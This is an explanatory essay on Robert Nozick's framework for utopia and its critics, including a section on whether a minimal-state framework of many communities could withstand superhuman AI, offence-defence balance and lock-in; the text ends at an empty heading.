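# Utopias of many chosen communities under a minimal state, and whether they could survive superhuman AI

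## The idea of a framework for many utopias, and the question AI raises

A framework for utopias, or meta-utopia, is an arrangement in which people form, join and leave very different communities while a common authority keeps those communities from attacking one another. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) gave the idea its best-known form in the last part of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). His common authority is a *minimal state*, or night-watchman state, which protects people against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract and does nothing else. It may tax its citizens to pay for police, courts and an army, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, it may not tax them for health care, schooling or poor relief. Most of the book defends this state on grounds of individual rights. According to Bader's *The framework for utopia*, the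 part on utopia aims to show that the minimal state is also inspiring and something people should strive for.

Later writers kept the many communities but changed the authority above them. Some made it weaker than a minimal state, some made it stronger, and some removed it. Since 2025, a few have proposed having an AI do its work.

Much of the new interest comes from people who expect *superintelligence*, which MacAskill (2026) describes in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* as AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, reviewed what people in AI alignment, effective altruism and neighbouring circles have written about life after advanced AI, and judged that meta-utopia is arguably the nearest thing they have to a consensus. These circles are small and their members read one another, so the agreement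 counts for less than it might. In his 2026 essay, written for the research institute Forethought, MacAskill mentions Nozick's scheme as one form that a good intermediate stage for humanity might take. He has also proposed a similar scheme.

### Why one ideal society will not do

Nozick asks the reader to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Henry Ford, Thoreau, Gandhi and Hugh Hefner all living in any one utopia that has ever been described in detail. Is it a city or farmland? Do people live in luxury or get by on little? Do they marry, own property, worship? Is life safe, or does it leave room for danger and heroism? Nozick finds it incredible that one set of answers would be best for all of them, and even more incredible that anyone now knows what those answers are.

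This argument works even if values are objective. Perhaps each person has one life that is objectively best for them, and these lives differ too much to fit into one kind of community. Or perhaps several very different lives tie for best for each person, and no single community is the best home for every combination of them. Either claim is enough for Nozick's argument. An opponent therefore has to hold either that people are much more alike than they look, or that their different best lives can all be lived in one kind of community.

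The second reply has some merit, since a large liberal city already holds both monks and nightclub owners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick unnecessarily assumes that people will seek out others like themselves, so that communities differ from one another but have little variety within them. But a city cannot give the monks a town without nightclubs, if that is what they want. Some ways of life require neighbours who share them, and for people who want to live that way, a mixed society is another utopia that somebody else has chosen.

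Even people who value the same things weigh them differently. A community that shares all income equally gives up some of its members' freedom to keep what they earn, and there is little reason to expect everyone to make the same trade-off. If there are many kinds of community, each person can choose the one that suits them best. Few will find a perfect fit, since there may not be enough like-minded people to fill their ideal community, but more will come close than if only one kind existed.

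Nozick also has an argument for readers who still believe that one society is best for everyone. They could try to find it by design, which means thinking up a society and then building it. Nozick compares this to cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time. The other method is a filter, in which people try out many communities, abandon those that work badly, and repair or copy those that work well. A filter requires less knowledge, because people only have to recognise failure when they live in it. So even someone who believes in a single best society has a reason to want many communities first.

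Nozick concluded that "Utopia will consist of utopias". A *framework* sets out what communities may not do to one another or to their members, and leaves everything else to the people who live in them. Nozick declined to guess how large the communities would be or what they would be like, and thought that nothing would look different ten minutes after the framework began.

### Communities, and the body that watches over them

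A *community* (Nozick also says "association") is a group that people join by choice and that sets its own internal rules, however strict. A commune may require all its members to share their income equally, with no exemptions for those who want to stay. It may ban books or regulate sex. Nozick, a libertarian, would condemn a state that imposed such rules on a whole nation, but he accepts them in a community because its members agreed to them. He remarks that perhaps no community inside the framework would choose to be libertarian. Other communities might tax themselves heavily to fund a Scandinavian kind of welfare state, or let only workers own firms.

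The framework excludes only one sort of utopia, which Nozick calls imperialist. An *imperialist community* approves of forcing its way of life on others. A sect that meant to convert people in the next valley at gunpoint would be one. Missionaries, who want everyone to live as they do but use only persuasion, can accept the framework. So can people who just want their own kind of community to exist.

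The communities need a *watchman*, a body, human or AI, that enforces the rules common to all of them. In Nozick's version, this is the minimal state, with its police and courts. The *common code* is the short list of prohibitions it enforces, such as "no community may invade another" and "no community may imprison a member who wants to go". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's framework protects the independence of communities, their freedom to recruit, and each person's freedom to enter and to leave. The freedom to leave matters most here, because it makes strict rules inside a community tolerable. *Exit* means a member's ability to leave, in law and in practice. A farmhand who is legally free to go, but who owns nothing and has never heard of anywhere else, has exit in law but not in practice.

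Communities can also harm each other unintentionally. A *spillover* is harm that one community's conduct does to others without an attack, as when a mining town pollutes the river that the next town drinks from. A code that forbids only invasion doesn't prevent spillovers, and every rule added against them limits what communities may decide for themselves.

### The assumption that AI puts in doubt

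The classic proposals assume, though their writers rarely say so, that no community can ruin all the others before somebody stops it. Nozick came close to stating this assumption. In his 1974 model of imaginary worlds, one association affects another only by drawing away its members. He then lists ways the real world differs, including that real communities impinge on each other, which makes self-defence and settling disputes necessary. He gives that job to a central authority and moves on.

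This was reasonable for the communities Nozick had in mind. No kibbutz or religious colony in 1974 could have ruined everyone else, as the two superpowers could have. If an aggressive commune had burned the farm next door, the police would have responded, the damage would have been local, and most people would have survived to learn from it. The threat of punishment would also have deterred others.

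The case for the filter also depends on this. Trial and error works well when the errors mainly harm those who make them. If one failed experiment can destroy all the others, no one is left to learn from it, and planning a single cautious design starts to look less foolish than it did in the example of the cavemen.

If every community had a superintelligence, a few hundred people with a grievance would have better weapons designers than any army has today. Whether the framework could survive this depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of a successful defence. If a village can make a deadly virus for the price of a car, while its neighbours must spend far more on filters and vaccines to survive it, the balance favours offence. Speed also matters, because a minimal state that arrives after the virus has spread can punish the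 village but cannot bring back the dead. The threat of punishment does not deter people who expect to die or to win.

This danger grows with the number of communities, since each new one might launch an attack. Suppose there are a thousand communities, and each has one chance in 100,000 per year of launching an attack that would ruin all of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so within a century is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63 per cent. A watchman who stops 99 in every 100 such attacks in time reduces the chance of ruin to about 1 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why variety, the framework's main attraction, counts against it here.

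Defenders could use the same AI to spot a new pathogen sooner, design the vaccine faster and find the holes in a neighbour's software before an attacker did. Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the answer may well differ between viruses, drones and computer networks. So superhuman AI does not refute the framework, but each proposal now has to ensure that peaceful communities can hold off aggressors, which Nozick could take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already leaves this open when it says that peaceful communities must discover how, "if at all", they can cooperate to hold off the imperialists.

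A community could end the arrangement without destroying the others if it became far more powerful than they are. A *decisive advantage* is a lead in power so large that no coalition of the others could resist its holder. A state whose AI could switch off every rival's weapons in an afternoon would have one. Ramsahoye describes a country that wins the race for AI and uses its lead to take control of the world. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives two reasons to think that AI pushes in this direction: human labour soon loses its value, and those who can spend the most on computing get greater mental powers than anybody else. Past rulers needed soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate, but a ruler who could replace both with machines would need far fewer people's consent.

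What such a ruler did might last. A *lock-in* is a decision or institution that later generations can no longer undo, such as a dictatorship whose AI police detect every plot against it forever. A framework also involves a small lock-in. Nozick asked whether people should be able to vote to replace the voluntary framework with a compulsory one, and answered that it should stay voluntary for good, although its details could change. With human officials, "for good" meant that the rule would be hard to amend, but an AI watchman might be able to make it permanent.

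The obvious way to guard against a dangerous community is to make the watchman state strong enough to find and stop an attack before it starts. But a state that can overpower any community, or all of them together, has a decisive advantage by design. Everyone then has to trust whoever directs or built it, and no one can leave its territory for a better one. Spreading force among the communities avoids this danger but leaves them exposed again to attack by a dangerous community. The later proposals differ mostly in which of these two dangers they treat as worse.

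### Four questions for every proposal

The proposals can be compared by asking who controls the use of force, what the common code forbids, who can leave, and what controls dangerous capabilities.

Nozick gave the watchman the tasks of preventing invasions, judging disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforcing the right to leave. He set aside the question of how to control a body strong enough to do this, saying he had nothing special to add to the existing literature on federations and on checks and balances. That literature is about human governments, which depend on many people's cooperation, so it may not apply to one AI that keeps the peace on Earth, or to an AI watchman in every star system.

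How much freedom communities have depends on what the code forbids. A ban on invasion alone is easy to state and leaves them free to do almost anything else. If the code also covers spillovers, the treatment of children, and research that might go wrong, the watchman gains a say in how people farm, teach and experiment. Even a short code may require a powerful watchman, since enforcing a single prohibition can take a great deal of force and surveillance.

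Nozick raised several hard cases about the right to leave a community and did not settle them. He asked whether a doctor may leave the community that paid for her training on the understanding that she would work there, and whether a man may leave his dependants, or leave just before his trial. Nozick thought children should know what other lives exist, but their parents may have joined a community precisely so that the children would not hear of the sexually free town a hundred miles away. He also believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, which is hard to reconcile with a minimal state whose duties include enforcing the right to leave. People who like none of the existing communities also need land to start another, and Ramsahoye points out that existing states own nearly all of it.

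The older proposals were least equipped to answer the question about dangerous capabilities. A community that makes a lethal virus in a sealed laboratory and never releases it has attacked no one, stolen nothing and broken no contract. If the code forbids only attacks, the state cannot act until one happens. Forbidding the virus itself would require someone to inspect every laboratory and every powerful AI in every community, including those whose members joined to be left alone.

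## Nozick's model of 1974: imagined worlds and stable associations

Nozick built his framework on a thought experiment, which opens the last part of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, in which no community can attack another. He asked which societies people would stay in if they could go anywhere else, including places nobody has yet thought of, whereas utopian writers had usually asked what the best society would be like.

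### Imagining a world and leaving it

Suppose Ann can create a world by imagining it, and then live in it. She chooses who else lives there, and can leave out most people now alive and add others who never existed. But every rational inhabitant of her world has the same power. Ben, whom she imagined, may stay, or he may imagine a different world and move there, and its other inhabitants may do the same. If everyone else leaves Ann's world, she can abandon it and imagine another.

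People stop leaving for new worlds when they live in a *stable* one, meaning that they can think of no other world that would last and that they would rather live in. Nozick calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants may leave for any other world they can imagine. If it forbids some of them to leave, he calls it "an east-berlin". A preferred world counts against the stability of the present one only if it would last. Ben can imagine a world where forty people admire him and cook his meals, but his present world can still be stable if those forty people would soon leave.

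A stable association is Nozick's substitute for the best of all possible worlds, since everyone in it thinks it is the best they could have. Bader points out that this claim is limited. Members judge only the institutions, so many of them can still be unhappy in love. They also judge by their current preferences, so an association can stop being stable when those preferences change. Variety has no value of its own in the model, so if everyone wanted the same institutions, one kind of community would be enough.

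Stability rules out some societies without any appeal to rights. Suppose Ann imagines a kingdom in which she is absolute monarch and lives off the labour of a thousand subjects. Her subjects can imagine the same kingdom without her, move there, and keep what they produce. The same applies to a ruling clique of any size if the rest would be better off without it. In general, no stable association contains a smaller group whose members would all do better on their own. Nozick notes that this condition is close to what game theorists call the *core*, the set of ways to divide a joint product that give no coalition a reason to break away.

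### The ban on made-to-order inhabitants

Ann can get around this by imagining a thousand subjects who want above all to be her slaves. They would never leave, because they would believe no better world is possible, and so her tyranny would count as a utopia.

Nozick therefore forbids any description of a world from which it follows that the inhabitants most want to live there, or most want to live with a certain person and obey him. Ann could get around this rule by saying nothing about what her subjects want and giving them the upbringing that, according to her theory of psychology, produces willing slaves. So Nozick also forbids descriptions that the imaginer knows will cause such wants. He allows effects that she does not know about, since she cannot exploit them. Bader suggests the simpler rule of filling each world with people generated at random.

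Ann may still imagine people who share a general principle with her, such as equal shares for all. Nozick admits that some such principles might be atrocious and that his model would not exclude them.

Outside the model nobody can enforce such a ban, because parents, teachers and preachers constantly shape what people want. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016) gives the example of a failed dancer who drills and berates her child into wanting to be a dancer. A world that grants this wish is hardly the child's best possible world. The essay proposes counting only authentic preferences, but concedes that nobody agrees on what makes a preference authentic. This is a serious gap, because in the model people's willingness to stay is the whole test of a good society.

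### What a member can ask for

Nozick next asks on what terms a group would accept a given person, say Ann. The others make the same comparison, between life with her and life without her, whether they are deciding to leave a world that includes her or to refuse her entry to one that doesn't. So no group will give her more than her contribution is worth to them.

She need not accept much less, either. Suppose Ann is a doctor, and a village would gain 100 from her arrival but offers her only 60. A second village that values her equally would profit by offering 70, and a third by offering 80. The villages cannot conspire to keep her pay down, because she can always imagine another village outside the conspiracy, so the offers rise towards 100. Economists call the amount that a person's presence adds their *marginal contribution*, and Nozick concludes that everybody in a stable association receives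 theirs, as workers do in a textbook competitive market.

This is bad for people who can add little, though Nozick mentions three things that may help them. Members may give part of their share away. If everyone in an association believes in some other rule, such as equal division, each member gets what that rule assigns. The belief has to be unanimous, because a dissenter can move to a world where everyone agrees with him. Finally, a person may gain far more from a group than the others give up, as when a newcomer enjoys village life without taking anything from the village.

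For this last reason, Nozick expects stable associations to contain varied people of similar ability who delight in one another's talents. He thinks no one would choose to be a "queen bee" among inferiors. That is a guess about what people like, and some people would rather be the star of a weak team.

### An illustration with three people

Nozick gives no formal proof that stable associations exist, and an invented example shows why he could not assume they do. Ann, Ben and Cal care only about their own shares. One person alone produces nothing, any two produce 12, and all three produce V, which they divide by agreement into shares a, b and c.

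Two of them will leave whenever their shares add up to less than 12, since they could then split 12 between themselves so that both gain. To keep all three together, the division must satisfy

a + b ≥ 12, b + c ≥ 12, a + c ≥ 12.

Adding these up gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 36. The shares add up to V, so V must be at least 18. Any V of at least 18 is enough, because equal shares then give each person at least 6 and each pair at least 12, so no pair can do better by leaving.

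| V | Equal share | What each adds to the other two | Can the three stay together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 18 | 6 | 6 | Yes, but only with equal shares |
| 24 | 8 | 12 | Yes, with many possible divisions |

The case of 15 is strange because the three produce more together than any two could, yet they cannot stay together. If they take 5 each, Ann and Ben leave and take 6 each. Cal, who now has nothing, offers Ann 7 and keeps 5. That leaves Ben with nothing, so he offers Cal 6, and Cal leaves Ann. Whatever deal they strike, two of them can both gain by making a different one.

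The example also shows that Nozick's claim that people receive what they add does not always hold. When V is 18, each person adds 6 and receives 6, as he says. When V is 24, each adds 12, but giving everyone 12 would take 36, more than the 24 available. In a stable association, no one receives more than they add, but some may receive less. Nozick's conclusion fits best where many similar groups compete and one more member makes little difference to how much the others add. He warned that his argument was only intuitive and that the economists' theorems do not carry over directly to his model.

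Perhaps Ann would foresee this and stay. Nozick allows in a footnote that rival plans to break away might become so entangled that nobody leaves. Under his definition of stability, people also ignore alternatives that would not last. This makes the definition circular, because whether one association is stable depends on whether others are. Bader thinks the circularity is harmless. To test whether a world is stable, one looks for a better one, then checks whether a still better and stable one would undo that, and so on.

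This works if the checking comes to an end, but it can go in a circle. Suppose only three deals are possible, each splitting 12 between two people: Ann gets 7 and Ben 5, Ben gets 7 and Cal 5, or Cal gets 7 and Ann 5. Ben would leave the first deal for the second, Cal would leave the second for the third, and Ann would leave the third for the first. If the first deal is stable, the third is unstable, which makes the second stable and the first unstable, a contradiction. Assuming the first is unstable leads to a contradiction in the same way.

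In Nozick's model, unlike in the real world, Cal can imagine a fourth person, Dan, and team up with him. Everyone is then in a pair and earning 6, so nobody wants to join a trio that produces 15 and gives each member 5. But the power to imagine more people can also prevent stability. Nozick's example is a community whose total benefit is the square of its membership. Ten members get 10 each and eleven get 11 each, so people keep leaving every community for a larger one, without end.

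### From imagined worlds to real communities

To apply the model, Nozick replaces worlds with communities that people can join if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and reshape as they like. Let Thousand Nations Bloom's *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009), a blog post in favour of competition between governments, points out that the model sets the costs of leaving and creating a world at zero. In reality both can be very high.

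Real communities can harm one another, and Nozick lists other ways the real world differs from his model. Nobody can create the companions they want, so the people who would value Ann most may not exist. Finding out about other communities takes effort, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

Because of these differences, staying in a community does not always show that it is the member's utopia. A farmer who would rather live by the sea may stay inland because she would lose her house and all her friends if she left. Her community may be stable, in that nobody leaves, but it isn't her utopia. Bader concludes that staying proves a community is utopian only where nobody uses force to keep people in and moving involves no expense or loss. No real community meets the second condition. Few members may leave because they are content, or because they are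 poor, frightened or badly informed.

Coming closer to an ideal also does not always make things better. Nozick draws here on the economic theory of the second best, which holds that if some conditions for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible may do harm. In the model, for instance, a community can do no damage by setting harsh terms, because anyone can leave at once for something better. If leaving costs a year's income, the same freedom to set terms may trap people, and some limit on the terms may serve them better. Nozick argues that his framework is better than arrangements further from the model, but says he has not established this. Whether his argument favours a minimal state over a larger one is a separate dispute.

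### Design devices and filter devices

Since people cannot imagine communities into being, they have to find good ones by a *design device* (planning) or a *filter device* (trial and error). The two overlap, because planners also discard many drafts on paper. Nozick answers that ideas for a society need a real trial, "not merely" a computer simulation, and that some good ideas occur to people only when they look back at customs nobody planned. Better simulations would weaken the first point, but only if they could predict how people come to feel about a way of life after years of living it, which people themselves often get wrong.

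The quality of a filter depends on what goes into it and what it removes. Anyone may propose a community under the framework, so design still has a role at the start. Nozick's candidates include the phalanxes of the French socialist Charles Fourier, the cooperative villages of Robert Owen, kibbutzim and yoga ashrams. As communities improve, their members reject arrangements they once tolerated, and founders of new communities have better examples to copy.

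Nozick sees one advantage here over biological evolution and another over fixed rules. People keep records, so they can revive an abandoned idea when circumstances change, whereas evolution cannot easily recover a lost mutation. Members also judge case by case. No one could write a rule in advance that rejected every bad community and no good one, but people can often recognise a bad one when they live in it.

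This filter is weak because it removes only communities that their members both dislike and can leave. A community may last for generations because it successfully hides the outside world from its young people. One that makes its members happy by poisoning the next valley's water also passes the filter, since the people it harms don't decide whether to stay.

Readers disagree about how much Nozick's argument depends on the filter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as central, because people know so little about which communities suit them that a process of discovery is the only sensible route to utopia. Bader calls this reading a common mistake and says Nozick uses the filter only to answer people who believe in a single best society. Nozick introduces the filter with the words "Suppose (falsely)" that there is one such society, which supports Bader. But he also says his arguments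 for the framework become stronger once the reader drops that supposition, so he meant the filter to count for people who believe in many good societies too.

### Strict communities under a permissive state

Because the model tests a community only by whether its members want to stay, it allows strict rules that they want. *A Framework for Utopia*, a summary by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, gives the example of Amish communities that do without electricity. Most outsiders think that electricity improves their lives, but as long as the Amish hold nobody captive, outsiders have no grounds for forbidding them to live without it. Let a Thousand Nations Bloom goes further and argues that how hard a place is to leave matters more, morally, than how bad its rules are. This is right when people can leave freely, since anyone who suffers can go. When leaving is hard, the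 rules matter too, because a harsher rule hurts more people who cannot easily leave.

Strict communities may also be small. In a 1978 essay described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick asked how many people would choose socialism if they had a reasonable alternative. He used Israel as his test case, where about six per cent of adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz. He suspected that socialists are tempted to impose their system because they sense that few people would volunteer. The figure is weaker evidence than he suggested, since people were choosing when joining and leaving required sacrifices. But it fits his model, in which communities that share equally keep only the members who believe in equal sharing.

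Nozick still has to explain why a commune may refuse its members the exemptions from sharing that a nation must grant. He rejects the obvious explanation, that people can choose among many communes but few nations. Even if almost everyone were a communist and no other kind of community could survive, he says, the lone dissenter would have to conform, and nobody would have violated his rights, because no one owes him help in living differently.

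His own explanation is that members of a small community meet face to face and cannot avoid a neighbour who breaks the common way of life, whereas citizens of a nation mostly just know that such people exist. A small community might also own its land jointly, and owners are entitled to set rules for their land. Neither reason applies to a strict community of two million strangers living on private plots.

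They also do not settle what a village may do on its public streets. If the majority may ban nudity there because the sight offends them, may they also ban anyone who is not wearing a badge to prove he has given to the poor? Nozick wrote that he did not know how to resolve this, and he left the question open.

Nozick also discusses communities that change. It is reasonable to tell someone not to join a strict community, but much harsher to tell a woman of sixty to leave one that became strict while she lived there, since her friends and most of her life's work are there. He considers making communities compensate members who object to such changes, but decides that no law is necessary because people can write compensation into their contract when they join, and use the money to leave. This protects newcomers who can foresee what might change and have enough bargaining power to insist on the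 clause, but not people born in the community, who never signed a contract.

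## Whether the model supports a minimal state

At the end of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick claims that the framework for utopia "is equivalent to the minimal state". He meant this as a separate defence of that state. The earlier parts of the book depend on a theory of individual rights that many philosophers reject, so he kept moral arguments for liberty out of the part on utopia. If this defence works, someone who rejects his theory of rights and thinks a state may tax the rich to feed the poor still has to explain why utopia would need a state that does so.

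Nozick's model of imagined worlds contains no state, and he never spelled out how it leads to one. Bader finds three arguments in the text: that the minimal state is inspiring, that people can accept it whatever their vision of utopia, and that it is the best means of reaching utopia. He concludes that none of them establishes what Nozick wanted.

### Is the minimal state inspiring?

Nozick worried that the minimal state looked dull because its supporters mostly list things it may not do. He answered that it is the closest real equivalent of the model. Each community inside it can be the best its members can imagine, so the state that allows them all should be inspiring too.

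Bader asks who would find such an arrangement inspiring. A woman who loves her commune has reason to be inspired by it, but to be inspired by an arrangement that also allows the casino town next door, she must value something else, such as variety or people living as they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people may enjoy seeing others flourish in different ways. Some do, but a monk who thinks the casino town is damning its inhabitants does not. Nozick needed an argument that assumed no particular view of the good life, and this one appeals only to people who already hold a certain kind of view.

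The argument also doesn't uniquely support the minimal state, because a tolerant welfare state has room for many communities too and might inspire more people. Bader grants the argument a modest use as a reply to the charge that the minimal state is dull, for readers who already accept that state on other grounds.

### Common ground for all utopians

The argument from common ground is stronger. If a state does everything a minimal state does and also bans polygamy, people who think a polygamous community is best cannot live in one. Compulsory schooling has the same effect on people whose ideal community has no schools. A minimal state imposes no such restrictions. Bader concludes that it is the most extensive state compatible with utopia whatever people want.

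If nobody wanted polygamy, a state that banned it would also be compatible with utopia, but only by luck, and the ban would have no effect. So in utopia no state does more than a minimal state does, whatever its laws. Bader argues that socialists and theocrats therefore have no objection in principle to the minimal state. They can object only that people want the wrong things and so are not ready for it.

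Nozick made a similar point when he wrote that any utopian would find the framework suitable for "a society of good men", since each utopian thinks good people would freely choose the pattern he favors. Most utopians also expect people to become good eventually. The exception is someone who believes people are incurably corrupt, so the right pattern must be imposed on them forever.

All this lets people judge for themselves which community is best. A critic may answer that utopia has to meet an objective standard, and that people can be content with a bad life because they have known nothing else. The philosopher Peter Singer complained that Nozick ignored the historical circumstances in which people make their choices. Bader replies that even an objectively good society should be recognised as good by its members. If so, they would choose it freely, and further laws would again have no effect.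 This is plausible for a finished utopia, but it does not help a girl whose village never taught her to read and who now sees no reason to leave.

### Whose preferences count

The argument works only if it leaves out how people want others to live. If Ann wants to live in a vegetarian village and Ben wants to live among hunters, both can have what they want. But if Ann wants the whole world to be vegetarian and Ben wants nobody to be, at least one of them must be disappointed.

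Bader therefore counts only preferences about the community a person belongs to. This excludes preferences about the framework, because a framework governs communities that the person never joins. If Ann wants a minimal state and Ben wants a world government, they cannot both get their way. Bader argues that because utopia is supposed to be the best possible world for each person in it, it can require only the satisfaction of preferences that everyone could satisfy at once. He argues that preferences about one's own community are the largest set that meets this condition without arbitrarily choosing whose wishes to ignore.

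This is not quite right, because preferences about one's own community can also conflict with what other people want. Suppose Ann's ideal community is a kingdom in which she rules a thousand subjects. Her preference conflicts with the wishes of a thousand people who would rather live elsewhere. Bader could reply that this conflict is accidental, since willing subjects might exist. But the conflict between an imperialist and his neighbours is accidental in the same way, since it would end if they came to agree with him. So preferences about one's own community are compatible only when each community can find enough willing members, which no state can guarantee.

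### The imperialist problem

*Existential* utopians, as Nozick calls them (Bader calls them existentialists), just want their own kind of community to exist, so they can support the framework wholeheartedly. *Missionary* utopians support it because free consent matters to them, though they do not much admire the room it gives their rivals. *Imperialist* utopians will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them, and Nozick replies that "you can't satisfy everybody".

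Several critics thought this response too quick. Fowler, in *Stability and Utopia; A Critique of Nozick's Framework Argument*, objected that communities will see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them". Simon Hailwood, in a 1996 book on Nozick, discussed how hard it is to justify neutrality between ideals without presupposing one of them. The philosopher Eric Mack, reviewing *Anarchy, State and Utopia* for the magazine *Reason* in 1975, pointed out that the argument excludes utopians who value coercion, either for its own sake or as a necessary step towards utopia. It therefore already relies on the belief in voluntary dealings central to theories of natural rights, and is not a separate defence of the minimal state. The exclusion also matters in practice because, as Philosophical Disquisitions notes, many imperialist communities already exist.

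Bader replies that the framework bars imperialist conduct but allows imperialist communities. He thinks Fowler and another critic, A. R. Lacey, missed this difference. A sect that believes in conversion by the sword may found a town, govern it by its own laws, and teach its children that the neighbours deserve to be conquered. Its members might prefer this town to any other community. They would also like a framework that let them attack, but preferences about the framework do not count. Bader grants Fowler that every framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. The only way to avoid this is to have no framework, which would satisfy only anarchists.

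He also says Nozick doesn't need a moral premise to rule out conquest, because the ban follows from the definition of utopia. If utopia must be the best world for each person in it, nobody there can be living under force in a community they reject.

The distinction between conduct and communities answers Lacey in the case of the sect, but it does not cover every imperialist, because a band that lives by raiding has no way of life left once the raids stop. Nozick says in a footnote that the framework is "incompatible with" utopias of force and dominance, so Bader's reading is more generous than some of Nozick's own words. The definition also still relies on a moral premise. Requiring utopia to be best for *each* person gives the unbeliever's wishes the same weight as the believer's, which a religious conqueror denies. Most people would accept this premise, but Mack was right that the argument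 is not fully independent of morality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether Nozick could instead exclude imperialists by appealing to how little people know about good communities. Utopians who recognise their ignorance have reason to let others experiment, and conquest ends those experiments. One might object that unrestricted war would teach even more, because it would show which communities can defend themselves. The encyclopedia answers that people would learn this under the framework anyway, since imperialists still exist there and the others have to guard against them. This argument gives imperialists a reason to hold back only if they doubt that they already know which community is best.

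### Stability by killing, force or brainwashing

Even if Nozick can deal with the imperialists, the argument from common ground does not produce the minimal state that he defends elsewhere in the book. Its only test is stability, meaning that everyone now alive belongs to the community they prefer. Bader observes that an argument for utopia that relies on stability alone does not even prohibit murder. Suppose a valley has a hundred inhabitants, of whom ninety are content and ten would rather live under different rules. The decent solution is to let the ten leave and start their own community. But the valley would also become stable if the ninety killed the ten, because everyone still alive would be content.

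The model does not prohibit kidnapping either. If the ninety drag a stranger into the valley, and after a year she likes it so much that she would not live anywhere else, the valley becomes her utopia, however she got there. Similarly, a locked gate becomes a problem only once somebody wants to leave.

The ninety could also brainwash the ten into liking the valley. Nozick bans made-to-order inhabitants only in imagined worlds, and the test for real communities includes no similar ban. The ten would probably have preferred not to be brainwashed. But that is a preference about how people treat them, and once the brainwashing has worked, they would not rather belong to any other community. If an AI could reliably change what people want, this might be the easiest way to make a community stable.

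These gaps arise because Nozick judges utopia differently from property. In his theory of property, a person justly owns something only if she got it in a just way, so a thief does not become the owner even if the resulting distribution seems fair. But he defines utopia only by the result. He could add a rule about history, so that a community counts as a utopia only if its members joined and stayed without violence or manipulation and nobody killed those who disagreed. This would close the gaps, but it would also bring back moral rules about how people may treat one another, which he wanted to leave out of the argument.

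The argument also leaves out property. Nozick wants the central authority to stop communities from seizing one another's people or "assets", but he doesn't settle who owns what in the part on utopia. If two villages claim the same river, each will think the other is stealing it.

### Contracts that forbid leaving

The two halves of Nozick's case conflict most sharply over promises to stay. Suppose Cal joins a religious colony and signs a contract to remain for twenty years, but loses his faith in the third year and wants to leave. On Nozick's theory of rights, the colony may hold him to the contract by force, and this is not coercion because he agreed to it. Bader calls this idea of coercion *moralised* because force counts as coercion only if it violates someone's rights.

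For the argument about utopia, it doesn't matter what Cal signed. He wants to leave and is being kept in by force, so the colony is not his utopia. Under the theory of rights, Cal may not leave, but the argument about utopia requires that he be free to, since otherwise not everyone can live in the community they prefer. A minimal state cannot follow both, because when Cal climbs the fence, the police have to either return him to the colony or protect him from it.

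Nozick took his theory of rights so far that he thought people could use the voluntary framework to contract themselves out of it. He added that if everybody did, it would not operate again until the next generation came of age. All the adults would then have lost the right to choose, which would be a strange outcome for a utopia based on free choice.

Unlimited exit also has drawbacks, because some communities that people want cannot exist without commitment. Few villages would spend years of savings on training a doctor if she could leave the day after she qualified. One compromise is to let contracts require people who leave to pay money, but never require them to stay. Many courts treat employment this way, making a worker who breaks a contract pay damages without ordering him back to work. This fits both halves of Nozick's case fairly well, since Bader notes that the argument about utopia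 conflicts only with exit costs high enough to keep people where they do not want to be. Damages that took Cal thirty years to pay would keep him in the community as effectively as the fence does.

### Is it the best means to utopia?

Nozick's remaining argument is that a minimal state brings people closer to utopia than any other arrangement. Whether it does depends on the facts, and Bader gives several reasons to think they will sometimes favour a larger state. Apart from the cost of moving, people may fail to join the community they would like best because nobody wants to go first, they wrongly believe it will not last, or they lack the willpower to move. If the state should free people trapped by force, it is unclear why it should ignore people trapped in these other ways.

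Some of these problems can be solved without a larger state. Suppose 200 families want to live in a new lakeside town, but none wants to be among the first ten to arrive. They can sign a contract that obliges each family to move only if at least 150 sign, and a minimal state will enforce it.

Moving costs are a harder case. Suppose a farmer would gain 15,000 from living by the sea, moving costs 10,000, and no bank will lend her the money. A state that lent it to her could leave her 5,000 better off and get its money back. But if she would gain only 8,000 and the state gave her half the cost, she would move and come out 3,000 ahead, while taxpayers lost 5,000. She would live in the community she likes best, but at a net loss of 2,000. So a larger state can sometimes bring people closer to utopia with a net gain, and sometimes only at a net loss. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the state may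 not raise the money by taxation in either case.

Nozick also ruled out some simple remedies for bad decisions, such as requiring people to take an information course or wait for a set period before they join a community. Someone who gave a commune all her savings in a week of enthusiasm might later wish that somebody had made her wait.

The framework does not ensure that people try new ways of living, either. Nozick accepted that they would be free to stagnate, and mentioned in a footnote that a state might get a better rate of experimentation by taxing people who do not innovate. He also admitted that his framework is not the only possible filter for finding good communities.

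A deeper difficulty is how to measure closeness to utopia. Utopia is defined as a world in which everyone has the community they prefer, but this definition gives no way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss in a world that falls short. If each person counts equally, getting closer to utopia can mean coercing someone. Suppose a village of fifty cannot survive without its only doctor, and she wants to move to the city. Forcing her to stay would let the other forty-nine live in the community they think best, so someone who wanted only to get as close to utopia as possible would have a reason to force her. Nozick regarded rights as *side constraints*, limits that people must respect even when crossing them would produce a better result. As Bader points out, an argument about the best means to a goal cannot justify such limits.

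### An upper limit under ideal conditions

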